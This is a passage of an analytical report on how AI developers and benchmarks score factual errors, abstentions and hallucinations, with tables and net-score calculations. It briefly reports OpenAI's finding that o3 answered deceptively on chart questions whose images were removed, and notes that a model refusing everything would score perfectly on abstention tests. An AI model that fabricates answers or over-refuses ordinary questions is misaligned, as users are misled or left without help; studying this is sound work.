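More seriously, the factual sections of these cards don't give the wording of the instructions, though Anthropic states that models answered without web search or other tools. One sentence in a prompt can change the results greatly, as the instruction to guess did for GPT-5-mini. If Anthropic's prompt encourages models to admit uncertainty, the net scores may overstate how cautious Claude is when a user asks a question without that encouragement.

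Anthropic also chooses the grader, which for Opus 4.5 was Claude Sonnet 4 on 100Q-Hard and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the other two tests. The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of that model's card is Claude evaluating Claude. The objection is weaker for short factual answers than for judgments of character or safety, because the grader only has to compare a response with a reference answer. When Anthropic tested its models for favoritism by telling them that Claude had written a transcript, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 changed their scores by less than 0.2 points out of ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed more bias. Those tests used transcripts of agents misbehaving, so they don't show whether a Claude grader too readily counts another Claude model's hedged error as an abstention.

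These problems matter less when a reader compares Claude models within one card, provided that Anthropic used the same prompt and grader for all of them. The comparison can still be awkward to read because many of the figures appear only in charts. A LessWrong post, *is claude mythos the most dishonest or does the system card*, points to a chart in the Mythos Preview card about questions with false premises. The caption calls the measure a "dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest value, 80%. But Anthropic describes the same model in the text as the most likely to push back on false premises, so the caption is almost certainly wrong and the chart shows honesty. A table with labelled columns would have made the mistake easier to catch.

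Customers who read only a launch announcement may not see any of these results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) opens with highlights on performance and safety, including a 680,000-line code migration that took less than a day, a web app the model made faster, and the best scores to date on Anthropic's automated audit of model behavior. The highlights don't include a net score or a rate of wrong answers, and the page refers readers to the system card for full details of the safety evaluation.

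## How OpenAI, Google and open-weight developers report factual errors

OpenAI's 2025 system cards reported the rate of wrong answers alongside accuracy. Readers can calculate a net score from the two, but OpenAI didn't include one, even after its own researchers had recommended penalizing errors. The hallucination section of the main GPT-6 card, published in 2026, reports only errors. For Gemini 3, Google reported only accuracy on SimpleQA Verified. Unlike Anthropic, neither company leads with a net score.

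### Accuracy and hallucination rate in OpenAI's 2025 cards

In April 2025, OpenAI tested its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The system card gave each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate", which it defined only as how often the model hallucinated. OpenAI's later figures show that the hallucination rate on SimpleQA is the error rate, or wrong answers divided by all questions. Artificial Analysis uses the same name for a different measure. GPT-5's reasoning version had a hallucination rate of 40% on SimpleQA by OpenAI's definition, and the same answers give a rate of 89% by Artificial Analysis's definition.

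Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced the PersonQA results. The last two rows below are calculated, on the assumption that the hallucination rate has the same denominator there.

| PersonQA | o3 | o1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59% | 47% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 16% | 48% |
| Abstentions | 8% | 37% | 16% |
| Net score | 26 | 31 | −12 |

o3 was more accurate than the older o1 but gave twice as many wrong answers. The break-even penalty is 0.71, so o1 is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least three quarters as much harm as a right one does good. If OpenAI had reported only accuracy, o3 would have looked like a plain improvement. Instead, the press ran stories about new models that hallucinated more. Willison doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared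 no further details of the test. The episode suggests one reason for a developer to prefer accuracy, since a separate error rate can turn a better model into bad publicity.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gave the same two rates on SimpleQA for seven models, all without web access. It has no row for abstentions, but the abstention rate is 100% minus the sum of the two rates. The last two columns of this table are calculated.

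| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstentions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 15 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 8 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | −8 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | −20 |

o4-mini is fifth on accuracy and last on net score. Even gpt-5-thinking-nano, which got fewer than half as many questions right, overtakes it once a wrong answer costs more than 0.3 points. OpenAI credited gpt-5-thinking-mini with a significant improvement in "abstention behavior" over o4-mini, although its table had no abstention figures to support this. It printed them a month later, in the post announcing the hallucination paper.

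OpenAI wrote in the card that SimpleQA measures accuracy on attempted answers, but the 22% in the table for gpt-5-thinking-mini is the share of all questions it answered correctly. Its accuracy on attempted answers was about 46%. A reader who took the description literally would conclude that the model gets nearly four in five of its answers wrong. The same description appears in the o3 card and in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compared two versions of GPT-5 in October 2025.

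The GPT-5 card's section on deception also reports tests of whether a model declines when it should. One uses AbstentionBench, which includes questions that have no answer or leave out essential information. gpt-5-thinking recognized 53% of the cases where it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts in another test, o3 responded deceptively 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. These results are good evidence that training can make a model admit failure more often. However, a model that declined every request would get a perfect score on both measures, so they should be reported alongside accuracy.

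### From the system card to the launch post

SimpleQA comes last in the hallucinations section of OpenAI's GPT-5 card, with two sentences of commentary. The section opens with a test that used prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations and allowed the model to browse the web. A grader, also with web access, checked the factual claims in each response. The accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows three measures.

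| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The third column is useful because a model can reduce its errors by claiming less. Per 100 responses, gpt-5-thinking made roughly 78 fewer wrong claims than o3 and 50 fewer correct ones, a good tradeoff for most purposes. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main made about 38 fewer wrong claims but 90 fewer correct ones. Under the scoring used for short answers, GPT-4o would score higher unless the penalty for a wrong claim were more than about 2.4 times the credit for a correct one. This comparison probably underrates gpt-5-main, since a shorter response may still contain everything the user needed.

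The absolute rates are less certain than the comparisons. When people independently checked the claims, they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people did, but a 25% disagreement rate is still large compared with an error rate of 4.5%.

According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here*, a newsletter article, the launch post included the graphs and the system card had more complete information. The measures are easy to mix up, as the article does when it reports that GPT-5 hallucinates 26% less than GPT-4o ("11.6% vs 20.6%") and 65% less than o3 ("4.8% vs 22%"). The 26% and 65% reductions are for claims, while the rates in parentheses are for responses, where the reductions are 44% and 78%.

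Anyone looking up GPT-5's error rate could have found any of the figures below. The OpenAI figures are for gpt-5-thinking, and the others are the GPT-5 results discussed in earlier sections.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations, with browsing (OpenAI) | Claims | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT conversations, with browsing (OpenAI) | Responses with a major error | 4.8% |
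| FACTS Parametric, no search (Google) | Questions | 31% |
| SimpleQA, no web (OpenAI) | Questions | 40% |
| AA-Omniscience, no tools (Artificial Analysis) | Questions | 49% |

All five can be right. The last three tests use questions that were hard for earlier models and don't allow searching, while the first two are closer to what a ChatGPT user would experience. The last three are more relevant to a company that builds on the model without a search tool, and OpenAI notes that many of its business customers' requests don't use browsing.

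A relative reduction is even less informative. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI found responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The article's summary describes this as 68% fewer factual errors, which is a different claim because a response with one error counts the same as a response with ten in OpenAI's figure.

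OpenAI had also tuned the new version to give shorter answers. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A response with ten claims then has a 40% chance of containing an error, and one with five has a 23% chance. Halving the number of claims cuts the share of faulty responses by 44% without making any claim more reliable. Some of the 68% reduction may therefore come from shorter answers. Reporting the number of correct claims, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, would show how much.

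### The GPT-6 cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a much shorter section on hallucinations. It describes one test, on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error in its response and how often it repeated the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second, especially at very low reasoning settings. The section contains no SimpleQA result, accuracy figure or count of abstentions.

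OpenAI doesn't explain there why SimpleQA is missing. It says it retired two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them. That reason wouldn't apply to SimpleQA without web access, where the best models answered only about seven in ten questions correctly in February 2026.

Flagged conversations have the advantage of coming from actual use, and they include longer and messier requests than SimpleQA does. But a response that declines to answer contains no factual error, so a model could achieve an error rate of zero by saying "I don't know" every time. Accuracy has the opposite problem, because it gives a model no credit for abstaining.

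The way OpenAI collected the conversations also favors new models. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. If a researcher reruns both on 100 conversations in which the first model erred, the first will do very badly and the second will err in only about ten, although the two are equally reliable. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set are much higher than in ordinary use. That section doesn't state which earlier models produced the flagged responses. If GPT-5.6 Sol was among them, part of Astra's advantage comes from the selection.

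The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on the smaller GPT-6 models, again lists only one test under hallucinations, on flagged conversations. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, gives factuality its own heading and describes Astra's performance in that area as state of the art. Whether Astra leads depends partly on the penalty for wrong answers. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Astra gave about 13 more right answers per 100 than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but also about 11 more wrong ones, so Argon scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times the credit for a right one.

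### Did OpenAI follow its researchers' advice?

In September 2025, the researchers advised penalizing confident errors more than uncertainty, giving partial credit for expressing uncertainty, and changing the main benchmarks instead of adding a few new ones. They also complained that accuracy-only scoring dominates model cards. OpenAI's own cards already reported error rates alongside accuracy. But the October 2025 addendum still didn't combine the two rates, and a year later the hallucination section for Astra had no score that weighs errors against right answers.

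OpenAI does subtract points for length on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions included in the Astra card. Longer responses tend to score higher because they have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's responses averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI publishes both scores and the average length, and states that models don't see the details of the penalty.

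This is a closed rubric with a fixed penalty. The reasoning behind it also applies to guesses, which, like longer answers, can raise a score without helping anyone. A SimpleQA row in the same format would give the net score, with accuracy and the abstention rate in brackets.

### The Model Spec's ranking

OpenAI also ranks outcomes in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The October 27, 2025 version puts a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). Accuracy does not follow this order, because it scores the last three the same. Any penalty above zero for wrong answers puts "no answer" ahead of them, so the ranking supports penalized scoring but does not determine the size of the penalty.

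With five outcomes there are two decisions to make, whether to answer and whether to hedge. Suppose a confident right answer earns 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. These values are invented, but they respect the ranking. If p is the probability of being right, the expected scores are

hedged answer: 0.8p − (1 − p) = 1.8p − 1

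confident answer: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

A model should abstain when p is below 0.56, hedge when p is between 0.56 and 0.91, and answer confidently when p is above 0.91. SimpleQA can't reward hedging, because its grader gives a complete answer the same grade with or without a hedge.

The Spec leaves the thresholds to judgment. As a rule of thumb, models should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could cause serious harm. This amounts to a penalty that varies with the stakes. By default, models should express doubt in ordinary words such as "I think" rather than percentages.

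The examples in the Spec only partly match the ranking. In one, the user asks for the MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the word "gremlin". A model that hasn't memorized it should say so and suggest a tool. A wrong hash is a violation even with "I believe" in front of it, and a worse one without, which matches the ranking. But in an example with a difficult mathematics problem, giving up after two failed approaches and offering a flawed solution with a warning both count as "minor issues", while replying that the question is too hard is a violation, just like a confident wrong solution. An abstention can therefore be as bad as an error if the model hasn't tried, and a scoring scheme can't capture this if it gives every "I don't know" the same number of points.

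Under the Spec, models should also put words such as "about" or "around" before uncertain numbers. This is sensible in conversation, but SimpleQA's grading instructions count a wrong number preceded by "around" as an abstention. A model that follows the Spec could therefore avoid error penalties without giving more correct answers.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model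 what to do in difficult cases. A numerical penalty for wrong answers would settle one such case, whether to answer at 60% confidence.

### Google's single figure

Google DeepMind's headline result for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified was 72.1% accuracy. The other 27.9% could be errors or abstentions. On FACTS Parametric, Google's own researchers found that the model abstained on only 1.4% of questions and got 76.4% right, which leaves about 22% wrong. If it abstained as rarely on SimpleQA Verified, it got between 26% and 27% of those questions wrong, for a net score (correct minus wrong) of about 46. On AA-Omniscience, which has harder questions, it got 40% wrong.

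If a model nearly always answers, readers can infer its error rate from its accuracy, but only if they already know that it rarely abstains. Google's research papers on both benchmarks include abstention figures, so the company could have reported them for Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing accuracy alone also tends to favor Gemini 3 Pro over competitors that abstain more, whatever Google's reason for choosing that comparison.

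On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Gemini 4 Argon gave 6 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro, but also 32 fewer wrong ones. Google now has a reason to report wrong answers separately, because accuracy alone would make this improvement in factual reliability look like a decline.

### Microsoft, Baidu and OpenBMB

Microsoft and OpenBMB release open-weight models, and their documents differ from each other as much as the larger companies' do. The table compares Microsoft's report with Baidu's and with the cards already described.

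| Developer | Document and date | Factual test | Outcomes reported | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Phi-4 technical report, 2024 | SimpleQA | Combined into the F-score | F-score, with a very small implied penalty |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini card, April 2025 | SimpleQA, PersonQA | Right and wrong | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 card, August 2025 | SimpleQA, among others | Right and wrong | None |
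| OpenAI | GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 | SimpleQA | Right and wrong | None |
| Google | Gemini 3 announcement, November 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | Right | None |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 report, February 2026 | SimpleQA | One figure of unspecified type | Not stated |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra card, hallucination section, September 2026 | Conversations flagged by users | Responses with errors, repeated errors | None |
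| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, September 2026 | AA-Omniscience, public questions | Right, wrong, abstained | Net score |

Microsoft had the most to gain from a larger penalty for wrong answers. In the phi-4 team's hypothetical example, the training slightly lowers the F-score but raises the net score from −88 to 0, so including a net score in the main results table would have shown the training's benefit.

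Baidu's single SimpleQA figure would be more informative with the share of wrong answers beside it.

OpenBMB left MiniCPM5-1B's flattering 1% hallucination rate out of its own results. The developers explained why in a reply to a user's question on the model's page, but far fewer people will see that reply than will see the leaderboard.

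## Penalties for false statements in retrieval systems and long answers

Most of the tests described so far ask for a single fact, so a response is right, wrong or an abstention. A longer answer can get ten facts right, get an eleventh wrong and leave out a twelfth. Since 2024, several benchmarks have extended penalties to such answers. The penalties still change the ranking, but graders also have to decide how much an answer left out, how serious each error is, and whether to count several false claims as one mistake.

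### Four grades for answers from retrieved documents

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark from Meta with 4,409 questions on finance, sports, music, films and general subjects. Systems can consult web pages and a structured database. A perfect answer earns 1 point, an acceptable one 0.5, a missing one 0 and an incorrect one −1. Acceptable answers are useful but contain minor, harmless errors. Missing answers include "I don't know", empty responses and requests to clarify the question.

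Only human graders use all four grades. Automatic grading merges perfect and acceptable answers and gives both a full point, which produces a net score. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did worse on that measure when it had documents to consult.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Right | Wrong | Missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 20.0 |
| With web pages and database | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% | 13.4 |

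With documents, the model answered about 27 more questions per 100, and got 10 of those right and 17 wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer is above the break-even value of 0.61, the model did better from memory. Yang and colleagues attribute the additional errors to irrelevant search results. They simply pasted in search results until the prompt was full, which cut off the right answer for over 30% of the questions, so better retrieval might have avoided the loss.

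The half point for acceptable answers matters when systems are close. In human grading of commercial assistants, ChatGPT Plus gave perfect or acceptable answers to 73% of the questions and Meta's own system to 62%. Their scores were still almost equal, at 41.5 and 41.4, because ChatGPT Plus was wrong more often (25% compared with 16%). If acceptable answers had earned a full point, ChatGPT Plus would have led by about two points.

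### Later retrieval tests

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CRAG-MM*, adapted the benchmark to questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. They dropped the half point and scored answers 1, 0 or −1. The 2025 KDD Cup, a data science competition, was based on the new benchmark. In *Solution for Meta KDD Cup'25* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a team from Meituan that entered the contest writes that it kept the half point, but the automatic leaderboard scores the team reports are equal to right answers minus wrong ones.

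The contestants, who had to use Meta's Llama models, often abstained. In the first of three tasks, the leading team declined 71% of the questions and scored 7.3 out of 100, while the fifth-placed team declined 94% and scored 2.9. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to reply "I don't know" to questions that the original model had got wrong, which raised their score on the third task from 7.0 to 13.2. Other improvements brought it to 15.1. They then reduced the share of refusals in the training data, and the score rose to 17.6, the highest on the automatic leaderboard. This team clearly adjusted its training to a penalized score. Nobody has shown that the developers of the commercial models in the Intelligence Index did the same, and they have more to consider than one contest score.

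CRAG-MM also tests conversations, in which an abstention can cost points. If two consecutive answers are wrong or missing, the test ends the conversation and gives zero for every remaining turn, as a frustrated user might. Suppose a model has just failed one question and could expect V more points from the later turns. If it abstains again, it earns nothing more. If it answers with probability p of being right, its expected score is p(1 + V) − (1 − p), so answering is worthwhile when

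p > 1 ÷ (2 + V).

If a correct answer is expected to earn one more point, the confidence needed to justify answering falls from 50% to 33%. A fixed penalty for errors can therefore create quite different incentives when answers depend on each other.

A business assistant may have to abstain even when its model could answer correctly. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* tested three commercial products on 1,000 questions, 18 of which the supplied documents couldn't answer. Any answer to those 18 lost 4 points, even a correct one, because the assistant was supposed to rely on the documents. Google's product answered them in 53 of 54 attempts, 33 times correctly. It had the highest accuracy, 96.8%, but its average score was 0.79, while OpenAI's product scored 0.86 with 94.8% accuracy. Without the special rule, the scores would have been about 0.85 and 0.87, so OpenAI's product would still have led Google's,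 but by less. The researchers work for the maker of the third product, which finished last on this score.

### When a contradiction costs more than an omission

A single grade is too coarse for an answer several paragraphs long. Meta's GAMUT benchmark (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*) instead gives each question a checklist, averaging about 15 items. One of its 1,813 questions includes a picture of a plate of jollof rice and asks what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. A grader marks each checklist item as met, partly met, missing or contradicted.

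The items fall into three tiers: "answer-critical", "valuable" and "context". Each tier has its own score:

tier score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted).

A contradiction subtracts two points from the numerator and adds two items to the denominator. The overall score weights the tiers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The next table applies these values to two hypothetical answers.

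| Tier | Cautious answer | Fuller answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-critical, 6 items | 5 met, 1 missing: 5/6 = 0.83 | 5 met, 1 contradicted: 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Valuable, 6 items | 3 met, 3 missing: 0.50 | 5 met, 1 missing: 0.83 |
| Context, 3 items | 1 met, 2 missing: 0.33 | 3 met: 1.00 |
| Overall score | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The fuller answer meets 13 items and the cautious answer meets nine, but the cautious answer scores higher. Without the false statement, the fuller answer would have scored 0.85.

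The formula also implies a confidence threshold. Take a tier with n items and a current score of s, and suppose the model replaces an omission with a guess. A right guess adds 1/n to the tier score, and a wrong one subtracts (2 + s)/(n + 1). The equivalent error penalty is therefore

L = (2 + s) × n ÷ (n + 1).

With six items, L is 1.7 if the answer has met none of the others and 2.4 if it has met the other five, so the model should be between 63% and 71% sure. Better answers face a higher threshold, as with SimpleQA's F-score, but GAMUT's threshold is never close to zero for a weak answer with no false statements.

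Published results show the penalty at work. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted | GAMUT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 11.5 | 30.5 | 5.9 | 51.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2 | 12.9 | 32.6 | 5.2 | 50.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 met the fewest items of the four models but outscored two of the others because it made fewer false statements. This result depends on the size of the penalty. In a simplified calculation that pools the items and ignores the tiers and the enlarged denominator, Opus 4.8 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro at a penalty of about 1.8 per contradiction, close to the 2 that GAMUT uses.

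Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on a test whose questions and checklists it had drafted, and it was also the main grader. The grading doesn't seem to explain its lead, since Claude Opus 4.8 gave it the same score and ranked all 14 models in the same order. The drafting is harder to rule out as a cause, although people revised the checklists.

A more basic limitation is that GAMUT penalizes a false statement only if it contradicts an item on the checklist, so an invented detail about something the checklist doesn't cover carries no penalty.

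### How much is missing?

On GAMUT, answers omitted between 29% and 68% of items, depending on the model, but contradicted at most 12%. An omission isn't quite the same as an abstention, though. A grader can tell that a model declined a SimpleQA question if it replies "I don't know." If a page about jollof rice doesn't mention thyme, the model may not have known about it, may have been unsure, or may have thought it too minor to include. The score counts all three the same way, so it doesn't measure whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge.

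Many questions also have no fixed list of required facts. If seven dishes would be good examples, GAMUT may require any two and credit the rest as less important. Someone has to choose that minimum, and 86% of the questions include at least one such open list.

*Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) describes a scheme for long answers that can penalize an omission more than a false statement. It awards marks point by point, like an exam. In its main score, missing key information typically earns nothing, while wrong information often earns half credit. That may suit an exam, where a nearly right answer shows some understanding, but it would encourage a chatbot to guess.

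### Deductions by severity

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 combinations of a model and a "harness", the program that supplies its tools, on 230 questions taken from real requests about finance. A checklist written for each question awards up to 100 points. An AI auditor then checks every factual claim in the response, including claims the checklist does not cover, against the material the system retrieved and, where necessary, outside sources.

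When evidence refutes a claim, the evaluator rechecks that evidence against the full response before deducting points. If the response didn't assert what the evidence contradicts, the evaluator deducts nothing. Otherwise, the deduction depends on the error's effect.

| Severity | Effect on the answer | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Doesn't weaken what the question asks for | 3 points |
| Major | Weakens an important fact, explanation or comparison | 12 points |
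| Critical | Reverses the main conclusion or breaks a key calculation | 25 points, with the total capped at 60 |

In one example, a response attributed an investment fund's fee to active stock picking, but the prospectus describes the fund as tracking an index. The evaluator judged this a major error and cut the score from 92.5 to 80.5.

How confident a model should be before making a claim depends on how severe a mistake would be. Suppose a claim, if true, would earn 5 points on the checklist. The evaluator reduces each deduction by any points already lost to the same error, so, before the cap, a major error scores 7 points lower than omitting the claim, and a critical error 20 points lower. A model should therefore include the claim only if it is at least 58% sure when a mistake would be major, and 80% sure when it would be critical. If a mistake would be minor, guessing never scores worse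 than omitting the claim, just as under plain accuracy. This is a reasonable way to match the penalty to the harm, provided the severity is right.

The deductions changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running on the Pi harness, ranked first on the checklist alone but lost 7.58 points and fell to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's Codex CLI, lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. The top three finished within 0.6 points of each other, so GPT-5.6 Sol's first place is uncertain, but DeepSeek's loss is too large to be chance.

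Claims that the auditor can neither confirm nor refute lose no points. This protects true statements whose evidence is hard to find, but also fabrications that nobody can check. These unresolved claims were 26% of the total for Seed-2.1-pro on the Trae Work harness.

### Judging severity and repeated errors

It is harder to grade how serious an error is than whether a statement is true. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) had AI graders and people rate errors by 21 open-weight models on a scale from 0 to 4, where a slightly wrong date is near the bottom and an invented court ruling is near the top. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but very different distributions of severity, so comparing error rates alone can miss differences in severity. However, the AI graders agreed only weakly with each other. In a manual check, they had exaggerated the severity in a third of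 the cases they rated 2, compared with 14% for human raters.

AgenticFinBench may have the same problem. Its auditor agreed with experts on 92% of the factual verdicts they reviewed, but the validation tasks didn't separately test whether it rated errors correctly as minor, major or critical. That rating can matter more than a disagreement about one fact, because moving an error from minor to major quadruples the deduction.

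One mistake can also produce several false claims. If a response misreads a company's profit, the growth rate, valuation and comparison with a competitor that it reports may also be wrong. A flat deduction of 8 points per claim would remove 32 points for these four claims. AgenticFinBench deducts points only once for claims with the same root cause, so a response with a major error of this kind would lose 12. The evaluator must therefore decide which claims share a cause. A response that repeats its mistake throughout loses no more points than one that makes it in passing, unless the repetition makes the error more severe.

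When the deductions reversed the order of two answers, financial experts agreed with the new order in 66% of cases and the old one in 20%. A flat penalty of 8 points per hallucinated claim matched their verdict in 55%. This supports the more elaborate scheme, but the two schemes differ in both their severity levels and their treatment of repeated errors, so it's unclear which difference helped.

### Longer answers carry more risk

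Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of length, mentioned earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol, in the model Kimi K3. They sorted its responses into four groups by number of claims. The share of responses with at least one refuted or unverifiable claim rose from 43% in the shortest group to 81% in the longest, but the share of individual claims that were refuted or unverifiable stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

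In other settings the claims themselves may become less reliable. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) proposes three possible reasons: early errors lead to later ones, a long text is harder to keep consistent, and a model uses up the facts it knows best and then relies on ones it knows less well. A system that keeps retrieving documents may be less affected by the third problem, which could help explain why Kimi's rate hardly changed.

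Counting claims instead of responses can therefore completely change a comparison. The table follows AgenticFinBench in defining a hallucination as a refuted claim that the system's own records don't support.

| Configuration | Claims per response | Hallucinated claims | Responses with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32 | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| DuMate, DuMate CLI | 39 | 2.38% | 41.7% |
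| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 127 | 0.62% | 41.7% |

DeepSeek's claims were almost four times as reliable as DuMate's by this measure, but its responses were more than three times as long, and the share of responses containing a hallucination was the same for both. The rate per claim is more useful to someone who looks up individual figures in a report, while the rate per response is more useful to someone who has to approve the whole report, because one false figure can be enough to send it back.
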